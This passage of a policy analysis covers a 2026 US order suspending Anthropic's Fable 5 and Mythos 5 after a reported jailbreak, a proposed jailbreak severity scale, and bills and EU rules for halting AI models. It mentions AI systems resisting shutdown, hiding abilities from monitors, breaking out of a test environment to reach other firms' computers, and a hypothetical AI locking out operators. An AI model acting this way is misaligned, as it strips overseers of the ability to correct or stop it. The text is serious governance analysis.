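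Several government officials were not persuaded. They told the New York Times that Amazon's document was misleading, because OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.5, had the same worrying abilities. So there was expert, or at least informed, dissent both inside and outside the government, and the procedure provided no way to register it.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order the next day. In his account, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separated Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift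 them once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks described what the jailbreak unlocked as the "operability of a cyber weapon".

Anthropic's own warnings strengthened the government's case. The company had said repeatedly that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for general release. Fable used the same underlying model, so the public's protection depended on its safeguards. If those had failed within three days, an official could reasonably act before anyone used the failure in an attack. thezvi rejects the government's case but puts this argument well by comparing the failure to a bear getting out of its cage, where the escape is what matters even if the bear has eaten only two flowers.

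The argument also explains why the government left GPT-5.5 alone. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level. A jailbroken GPT-5.5 might do everything that Amazon had got Fable to do, but its underlying model was not as capable as Mythos.

Amazon's warning was also more credible than most because a shutdown could hurt its investment, but the warning still needed checking. It may also have changed as it was passed along. The Financial Times, as quoted by thezvi, reported that Jassy raised general concerns about frontier models rather than a complaint about Anthropic in particular. The officials who decided may therefore have been more certain about Fable than Jassy was when he called them.

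The weakest part of the government's case is the alleged refusal. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic first responded that "this is not a real issue". A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the matter, and someone briefed on Amodei's calls told the New York Times that the company was happy to discuss it. Anthropic clearly didn't withdraw the models when asked, but it is less clear whether it refused to repair them. Ninety minutes would have been enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to retrain its safeguards.

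### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that Friday night, complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration it believed was the basis of the order. The demonstration involved a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

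Anthropic's argument depended on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, while a narrow one gets a model to do a specific thing it should have refused. Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before release, and none had found a universal jailbreak. Narrow ones exist for every model on the market. Anthropic argued that if one of them were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, a power Amodei had proposed two days earlier, but wanted the government to use a transparent process set out in law.

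The threshold formula helps show how the two sides could accept everything in Amazon's report and still disagree about the order. Withdrawing Fable could prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't do just as well with something else. Suppose that a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false halt, but that other models could do 99% of the same damage. A halt then averts only 1% of the loss, and the threshold probability rises from about 2% to 67%. This is roughly Anthropic's view. The government saw the jailbreak as a sign that somebody would soon reach abilities that only Mythos had. On that view, a halt would avert most of the loss, and the threshold would stay near 2%.

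An experiment could have helped decide between them. thezvi suggested testing whether the jailbreak let Fable do tasks that Mythos could do and weaker models could not. The government could have suspended Fable for a few days while CAISI ran that test. Neither side has published a result from it.

Anthropic had obvious reasons to play down the danger, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. But it did let one outsider check its claim. It gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had advised on an international agreement controlling exports of military and dual-use technology. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported her conclusion that the researchers had not meaningfully bypassed the safeguards and had obtained only ordinary defensive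 work. She called the export controls "heavy handed" and "misguided".

Moussouris was well qualified, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she appears to have been the only outside expert who had read the report. The administration could have named a second expert to read it. Instead, according to Axios, officials dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", though her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly.

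### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, security experts published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatures on Monday morning, SC Media later counted 126, and by Tuesday there were nearly 150, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

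The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They said that GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could all do what the jailbreak had got Fable to do. They also thought the order would make the country less safe, because Chinese models were only months behind and taking the best tools away from defenders would help attackers catch up. They did not oppose regulation, but wanted it based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions no wider than safety required.

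The list included at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives. The signatories included Joe Levy, who runs the security company Sophos; Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of Veracode; Sandra McLeod, Zoom's head of security; Abhishek Arya, a principal engineer at Google; and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer.

The 150 signatories know a great deal about how attackers work and which tools they already have. But if Moussouris was the only one who had read Amazon's report, the others were relying on her, on Anthropic and on their own experience with similar models. An official should give the letter more weight than one expert's opinion, but far less than 150 separate examinations of the evidence.

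Some security experts also criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, opposed the order but complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing down its abilities. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter's statements "contradict each other" and that most defenders had no access to Mythos. That lack of access suggests defenders lost less than the letter implied. Fable was open to everyone, but its safeguards were so strict that security workers joked on launch day about its refusal of basic defensive tasks. The organisations in Project Glasswing, which had access to Mythos, probably lost the most.

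All these objections came after the shutdown. In the day before it, officials heard from Amazon and at least five other companies that were worried about Fable. No published account mentions officials consulting an outside sceptic.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington that weekend. Talks had stalled by Tuesday, partly because officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many specialists say no one knows how to build. The talks then became more practical. A US official told Axios that Anthropic arrived wanting to prove it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, so it had to make more.

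On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after what *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) described as a review of the national security concerns. Fable returned to users around the world the next day.

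The model with fewer safeguards came back first, to users the government trusted. Lutnick could have written an exception for those users into the original letter. Nobody had reported a failure in the controls on who could use Mythos 5, and thezvi argued there was no reason to withdraw it even if the Fable jailbreak was real. The export rule also shut out people who could have helped, including foreign researchers at Anthropic and the British institute that had tested Fable's safeguards. Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one.

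The order made allies warier of relying on American AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. This loss of trust should count among the harms of a false halt, though it is hard to quantify and doesn't end when the model is back online.

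### What the later tests found

The most detailed results come from Anthropic, which reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon over the following two weeks. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws that Fable had found. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how an attacker might exploit a flaw. Every model that Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

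A company testing its own product is not an ideal source, but the result agrees with the open letter and with what Moussouris and some of the government's own officials had said. Other laboratories could also check it, since most of the models are public. It is therefore fairly certain that weaker models could match this particular finding, but less certain that no variation on the jailbreak could have gone further.

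Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often.

CAISI's opinion has reached the public only through others. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The US official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate. Both could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that needs fixing. CAISI is the one expert body inside the department that issued the order, and its results could help the public judge whether the order was justified. But Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that, only days after the executive order of 2 June, officials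 had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

### A scale for the next jailbreak

Much of the June dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify taking a model offline, which nobody had agreed on beforehand. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four measures and adds up the scores.

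| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even expert attackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

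The total sets a minimum level. A scorer may raise the level, for example because the problem has no quick fix, but may not lower it. This guards against a developer playing down a bad score.

Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe, but the same behaviour would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

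If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would also score CJS-0. The scale therefore reflects Anthropic's view that a jailbreak is only as dangerous as the extra ability it gives an attacker. An official who worries about the safeguards failing at all would have to argue for raising the level, and the draft doesn't make clear how far that is possible once the score is zero. If the government had helped set the scale before June, it might have insisted on a separate measure of how close a jailbreak came to the abilities the safeguards are meant to block.

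Such a scale could still save time. With one, Lutnick and Amodei could have spent more of Friday afternoon arguing about whether weaker models could do the same thing, which tests can answer, and less about whether the company was taking the matter seriously. But the draft doesn't say who does the scoring when the developer and the government disagree, or at what level a government should order a halt. It also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help an official who feared that a model was escaping its developer's control.

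An agreed scale would also need regular revision as ordinary tools gain abilities that once looked alarming. For example, the safeguards on a later model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, allow all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

### One signature to stop, many approvals to restart

One official's signature was enough to stop the models in about a day, but restarting them took 18 days and involved CAISI, the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office, with agency heads gradually approving the restart. Making it easier to halt than to restart makes sense if a missed danger would be far worse than a false halt, but no one seems to have chosen the imbalance for that reason. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and the order set no date by which the government had to confirm it or let it lapse.

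The speed would have been valuable if the jailbreak had given the public access to Mythos. It probably hadn't, judging by the evidence that has come out since, and a few hours with Amazon's report and a rival model might have been enough to raise serious doubt. Having one person decide was less of a problem than letting that person decide without a written technical finding, a reply from the developer or an expiry date. A single official could have had all three by the end of the weekend, perhaps while temporarily suspending Fable. Even thezvi, who thought the order absurd, believed that the White House needed the power to take such a model offline and that Anthropic should have complied first and argued afterwards.

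A grudge may also have motivated the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over military uses of its models, and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated its latest trouble. But Bessent had helped repair relations with the company that spring, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon quarrel had nothing to do with the order. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the order was an honest mistake, a cautious decision or a punishment.

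Whatever the motive for the letter, it gave other developers a strong reason to act as though they needed a licence, ten days after an executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. In early July, OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 while it talked to the government every day.

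Outsiders would find it harder to judge a single official's order to halt training than the order that took Fable offline. Fable was a finished product, so outsiders could compare it with its rivals, and millions of users noticed when it disappeared. Few people outside a company would know that a training run had stopped, and fewer still could judge whether the reason was good. The June letter could not have stopped a training run anyway. It controlled who could access the models, so Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept using them and training their successors.

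## American proposals that give the decision to one official

On 23 July 2026, six weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, members of Congress introduced two bills that would each give a cabinet secretary explicit power to halt an AI model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a prediction of danger, while the AI Kill Switch Act would make the Secretary of Homeland Security wait until something had gone wrong. Neither bill would let a scientist order or veto a halt, so the secretary would decide which experts to believe if they disagreed.

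Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, to add wording on containing AI systems.

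### The Commerce Secretary's order, step by step

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce may halt a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk can qualify as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

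The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be close at hand, but the harm could arguably be years away. Two scientists who disagreed only about when a model might cause a disaster could both agree that the risk is present today. A court might read "imminent" more strictly, since the drafters presumably included the word for a reason.

The bill sets a deadline for almost every step.

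| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Auditor refers an imminent danger to the Secretary | 72 hours after the auditor's determination |
| Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days after issuing it |
| Developer asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the developer receives it, at the latest |
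| Final order lapses | 90 days, unless the Secretary renews it |
| Secretary answers a developer's request to lift an order | 14 days |

The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of danger to issue a provisional order. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing that the danger is too close to allow it. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. To continue the halt, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order before the provisional one lapses. If the developer waits ten days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, only five days remain to make the finding and issue the final order. A final order can run indefinitely, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

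At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This requirement protects the developer less than it seems to, because the Secretary also decides the outcome and chooses the hearing officer, if one runs the proceedings.

The federal district court in Washington can review a final order and may overturn it if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, judges ask whether the official considered the evidence and explained the decision rationally, but they don't usually decide which scientists were right. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it.

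A company that ignores an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. The maximum over the 45 days of a provisional order would be $450 million, which the largest developers could afford. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order could also go to prison for up to ten years, which would probably matter more than the fine to executives deciding whether to comply.

The Secretary can limit an order to certain users or uses, and can also allow a model to run only with certain safeguards. But unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. Developers often use one model to help train the next, so a mistaken order could delay a company's whole line of products. Because a mistaken halt would do more harm, it would take a higher probability of danger to justify a halt.

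### How the bill would have changed the June dispute

The FRONTIER Act would have improved on the letter to Anthropic by requiring Lutnick to state a preliminary basis for the order, describe what would get it lifted, and tell four congressional committees within three days. The order would also have lapsed by late July unless he confirmed it. But he would have had to publish only the final orders, not the provisional ones, so the public might not have heard about a provisional halt to a training run until it was over.

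The bill doesn't clearly settle the main technical argument of June, which was whether Fable's jailbreak mattered if rival models could do the same things. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts towards a catastrophic risk only if that help "is not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that GPT-5.5 and Kimi already made such help publicly available. But a separate exception for public information applies only when people can get the information from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a general-purpose AI model, so the government could have replied that Congress meant to ignore what rival models can do. That reading would make it much easier to halt a model even when withdrawing it achieves nothing.

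Under the bill, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model by any other route because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt. This would have made it harder to use an export rule to shut down a model, but officials could have avoided the ban by giving a different reason, such as Chinese access to Mythos.

The President would still have great influence over the decision. The bill gives the authority to the Secretary alone, but a President can dismiss a Secretary who refuses to use it or who uses it against the President's wishes. The bill also would not stop a President from directing a halt, as Trump reportedly did in June.

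### What the auditor and the department's scientists can do

The licensed auditor, which the bill calls an independent verification organisation, is the only technical expert who can make the Secretary consider a halt. The auditor can see the developer's unredacted records and question its staff. It must report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information undermines an earlier finding that the risks were under control.

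Before referring a model, the auditor has to judge that the developer has failed to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it makes the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The auditor must therefore decide how much danger a useful model is worth, a value judgement that voters never gave it the authority to make. The Secretary only has to find that the danger exists. It would make more sense for the auditor to report how likely and how severe the harm is, and for the Secretary to explain publicly why the benefits do or don't justify the risk.

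Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire such an auditor. The Secretary could still halt a smaller company's model, but would have to learn of the danger another way, such as from the company's own incident reports. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have up to a year after the first suitable auditor was licensed to hire one. The first compulsory referral might therefore come 18 months or more after the bill became law.

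Auditors would have reasons both to report dangers and to stay quiet. An auditor could be reluctant to report problems because the developer hires it. But it can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. A cautious auditor might therefore report doubtful cases to protect itself. The department would need to know which auditors do this before deciding how seriously to take a referral.

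The same department issues and revokes auditors' licences. It can revoke a licence if an auditor's methods have become obsolete, and officials tired of false alarms might be tempted to apply this ground too broadly. Panels of outside experts can advise the Under Secretary for AI Security on licensing, which offers some protection. These are the only scientific panels with a formal place in the parts of the bill that govern auditors and halts, and they have no role in deciding whether to halt a model.

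The Under Secretary is the only person the Secretary of Commerce must consult about an order. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary as a new officer whom the Secretary appoints. A Secretary who wanted agreement could choose someone likely to agree. The bill does not require the Under Secretary to be a scientist or to put dissent in writing.

The department's own scientists get a firmer role only if the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger in question. The department must then apply those methods before issuing a final order and attach the results, so the developer, Congress and eventually the court would see any assessment that contradicted the Secretary. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who dislikes being contradicted has a reason not to. Even if published methods exist, a provisional order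 needs no technical assessment.

The protections in this system mostly guard against false halts. A developer that objects to an order can ask for a hearing, apply to have the order lifted and later go to court. An auditor whose warning the Secretary rejects cannot appeal, and the Secretary doesn't have to answer the referral in writing or report the refusal to Congress. State attorneys general can ask to receive referrals, so a few outsiders might hear of the warning. The attorneys general can enforce the auditing rules but cannot order a halt under this bill.

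### Homeland Security's power after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to switch off their models. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill lets the Secretary act only after a "covered incident".

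A covered incident can be any of these events, as long as it happens outside structured testing:

- the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- unintended behaviour by the system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the developer loses control of the system.

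The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. None of these officials has to be an AI scientist, and the two the Secretary consults can't block the order. The Commerce Secretary could relay CAISI's views, but the bill doesn't require it.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
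|---|---|---|
| Must agree | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Must be consulted | Under Secretary for AI Security | Secretary of Commerce and Director of National Intelligence |
| Can force consideration of a halt | A licensed auditor | Nobody |
| Condition for a first order | A preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident |
| Can stop training | Yes | No |
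| Length of a first order | Up to 45 days | No limit stated |
| First appeal | To the Secretary, who has 30 days to decide | To the Secretary, who has 5 days to decide |

One advantage of waiting for an incident is that experts who disagree about the probability of a disaster may still agree that a model disabled its monitor. The threshold is also low, because a model that conceals what it is doing can trigger an order before it has hurt anyone. But a company has 15 days to report an incident, and the system could do a lot of damage in that time. An order also can't prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first clear sign of danger.

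The exclusion for structured testing also leaves unclear when a test ends. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) linked the bill to OpenAI's model breaking out of its testing environment, yet that episode began in an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was part of a test, and the government could have argued that the test ended when the agents reached another company's computers. The government's argument seems stronger, but a clearer definition would avoid the dispute. The exclusion would matter even more for a model that resisted containment without leaving the laboratory, as some of the employees in Mills's report described.

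The bill also misses some companies. It covers only those that offer a frontier system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from such technology. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model but sold nothing would not be covered, however dangerous the model was. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could halt that laboratory's work, but no auditor would recommend it.

### One disagreement under both bills

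Suppose a large developer is halfway through training a new model. Its auditor tests a saved copy and concludes that the model can give dangerous help with designing a virus and hid this ability in earlier tests. The auditor puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10%. CAISI's testers examine the same copy, fail to reproduce the result and put the probability at 1%. If the threshold for a halt is again about 2%, only the auditor's estimate supports a long halt.

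Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor refers the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and may listen to CAISI, but the bill has no rule for weighing one finding against the other.

If the Secretary believes the auditor, a provisional order can stop the run immediately. The developer's lawyers would probably object that the law doesn't yet apply. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A half-trained model may meet neither condition. The government could answer that the bill expressly covers development and counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. No court could consider the argument until the Secretary issued a final order, so the run could stay stopped for up to 45 days.

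CAISI's dissent might never come up at the hearing. The Secretary must give the developer all the information "on which the Secretary relied". If the Secretary read and rejected CAISI's report, the department could claim that the Secretary had not relied on it. The developer would probably know that CAISI had tested its model and could demand the results, but the bill doesn't clearly entitle the developer to them. Requiring the Secretary to hand over contrary findings would fix this with little added burden.

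If the Secretary believes CAISI, training continues. The auditor can repeat its warning in its next regular report, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of that report within 30 days of receiving it. But the report might be months away, and the model could be finished by then.

Under the bill, the Secretary could handle this case better by pausing the run while a second auditor tries to reproduce or validate the first auditor's findings. The Under Secretary can order such an assessment at any time. If the new tests would reveal the danger in time, the threshold for a six-week pause could again be as low as 0.2%, so both the first auditor and CAISI should accept the pause. The Secretary would then have to choose between them only if the second assessment failed to settle their disagreement.

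Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no power to act, because the auditor has no official role, the list of permitted orders doesn't include stopping training, and a prediction of danger isn't a covered incident. If the model then hid its actions from a monitor during ordinary training, the developer would have to report it within 15 days. The Secretary could then order the developer to stop running the model. The developer could appeal within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime.

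An order to stop running the model might also interrupt its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds, so it has to run constantly. Homeland Security could argue that the order covers this training. The developer would reply, reasonably, that Congress left training off the list.

### Other proposals in Washington

The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), gives no official the power that these bills would create. Its system for showing new models to the government is voluntary, so an official who finds a danger can ask a company to wait but needs other legal authority to stop it. For this reason, the government used an export rule as an emergency halt less than two weeks after the order.

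Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that senators were debating a milder power for the Commerce Secretary, who could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This could produce better evidence before an emergency, since a company's failure to supply the proof would give the Secretary a reason to look closer. But two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election.

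Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to make more of the decision itself. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Congress would decide in advance that no benefit justifies the risk of such a system, so no secretary would have to weigh benefit against risk in an emergency. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular model was superintelligent or about to become so. Scientists disagree about that as much as they do about danger, and the department's secretary would normally make the final decision.

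In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline for another bipartisan bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An outline can name a decision-maker, but whether an adviser can block an order will depend on the bill's final wording. In the FRONTIER Act, it depends on a single clause about concurrence.

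States might also keep some power to order a halt. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. It does not list emergency halts among these areas, and it would bar only federal officials from using other routes to a halt. A state could therefore try to give its governor or attorney general a similar power. Developers would certainly challenge it, and a state that couldn't require audits would have trouble finding evidence to support an order.

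### The critics and the sponsors

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but leave it "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when a shutdown would be justified.

On the first point, each bill is clear, but the two name different secretaries. They could also conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that authorises a halt because of imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentions the relevant section, which the AI Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security might argue that it was responding to a past incident, not a future risk, but a company facing an order could ask a court to decide during the emergency. A one-sentence amendment would prevent this conflict.

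The criticism about what a switch would turn off applies mainly to the AI Kill Switch Act. That bill is ambiguous about models that a company uses only internally, and it has no procedure for ending a shutdown. The FRONTIER Act addresses both issues.

Neither bill does much to answer the third question. The FRONTIER Act leaves the Secretary to decide how probable a "material" risk must be. Homeland Security would have an incident to cite, but would still have to judge whether one act of concealment justified shutting down a system that millions of people use. Klaassen and Frazier also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. Such widespread worry could make it politically easier to order a halt, including a mistaken one.

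The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the switch itself is the danger. The article opens with an imaginary AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. A legal order would be useless by then. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring companies to prepare shutdown controls in advance and Homeland Security to verify that they carried out an order. But any control that works on a system used by hospitals and airports is also a target for attackers, and the bill's supporters would need to show that companies can protect it.

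Lieu mainly argues that the danger has already arrived. He told CNBC in August that Congress needed to pass the bill that year because advanced "closed-weight" models, whose weights the developer keeps private, were already hacking other companies without authorisation (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The limit to closed models matters because neither bill gives the government a way to switch off downloaded copies of an open model. If an open model could do the same harm, halting a closed one would avert less of the loss, and the threshold for an order should be higher.

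The Next Web's worry that the Trump administration would control the switch applies to both bills. Lieu, a Democrat, evidently thinks the risk is worth taking, since his bill would give the power to a Republican administration. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, also from both parties, rely more on procedure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a national framework based on risk. The bill's expiry dates and court review would make it difficult to prolong a vindictive halt. They would do less about a Secretary who spared a favoured company, because the company would have no reason to complain and the auditor would have no one else to persuade.

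Some supporters of regulation want changes too. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). One useful change would be to require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send the answer to Congress with the auditor's findings. The Secretary could still say no, but would have to give reasons that other scientists could check.

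## The European Union's scientific panel, which can warn but not order

The European Union has a standing panel of independent scientists with a legal right to warn the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a particular AI model. Neither American bill would create such a panel. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must decide whether to investigate when the panel issues a warning. But only the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market, and it doesn't need any scientist's agreement to act or to refuse.

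These rules apply to general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. That threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, handles daily enforcement.

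### How the Commission chooses the scientists

Article 68 of the AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 68*, sets up the panel and requires the Commission to select members for their up-to-date scientific or technical expertise. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the panel to 60 members, who apply through a public call and serve renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, each EU country, as well as Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, has between one and three members. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries.

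A panel chosen only for its knowledge of the strongest models would probably include more Americans, since most of the leading developers are American. The panel's mix of nationalities may reduce its expertise somewhat, but it should make its warnings easier for the EU's 27 governments to accept.

Panel members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare their interests, including relevant interests of close relatives, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. With no company staff on the panel, its scientists depend on whatever information the AI Office can get for them.

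The rules protect the scientists less well from the Commission. It appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation, decides who works on which task, and can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. The AI Office also helps run the secretariat. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and they can start work on a warning without permission. But the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so they are unpaid when they prepare a warning on their own initiative.

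### The vote behind an alert

Article 90 lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert". In the text on ai-act-law.eu, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Like the American bills, the article doesn't specify a probability, but "reason to suspect" is a low standard. A scientist who put the probability of a disaster at 5% could reasonably think a model met it.

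An alert needs votes from a simple majority of all the panel's members, which is 31 when the panel has 60. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. However, the regulation requires the panel to make rules for voting by "silence procedure", in which members who don't object before a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, an alert could pass even if few members had studied it.

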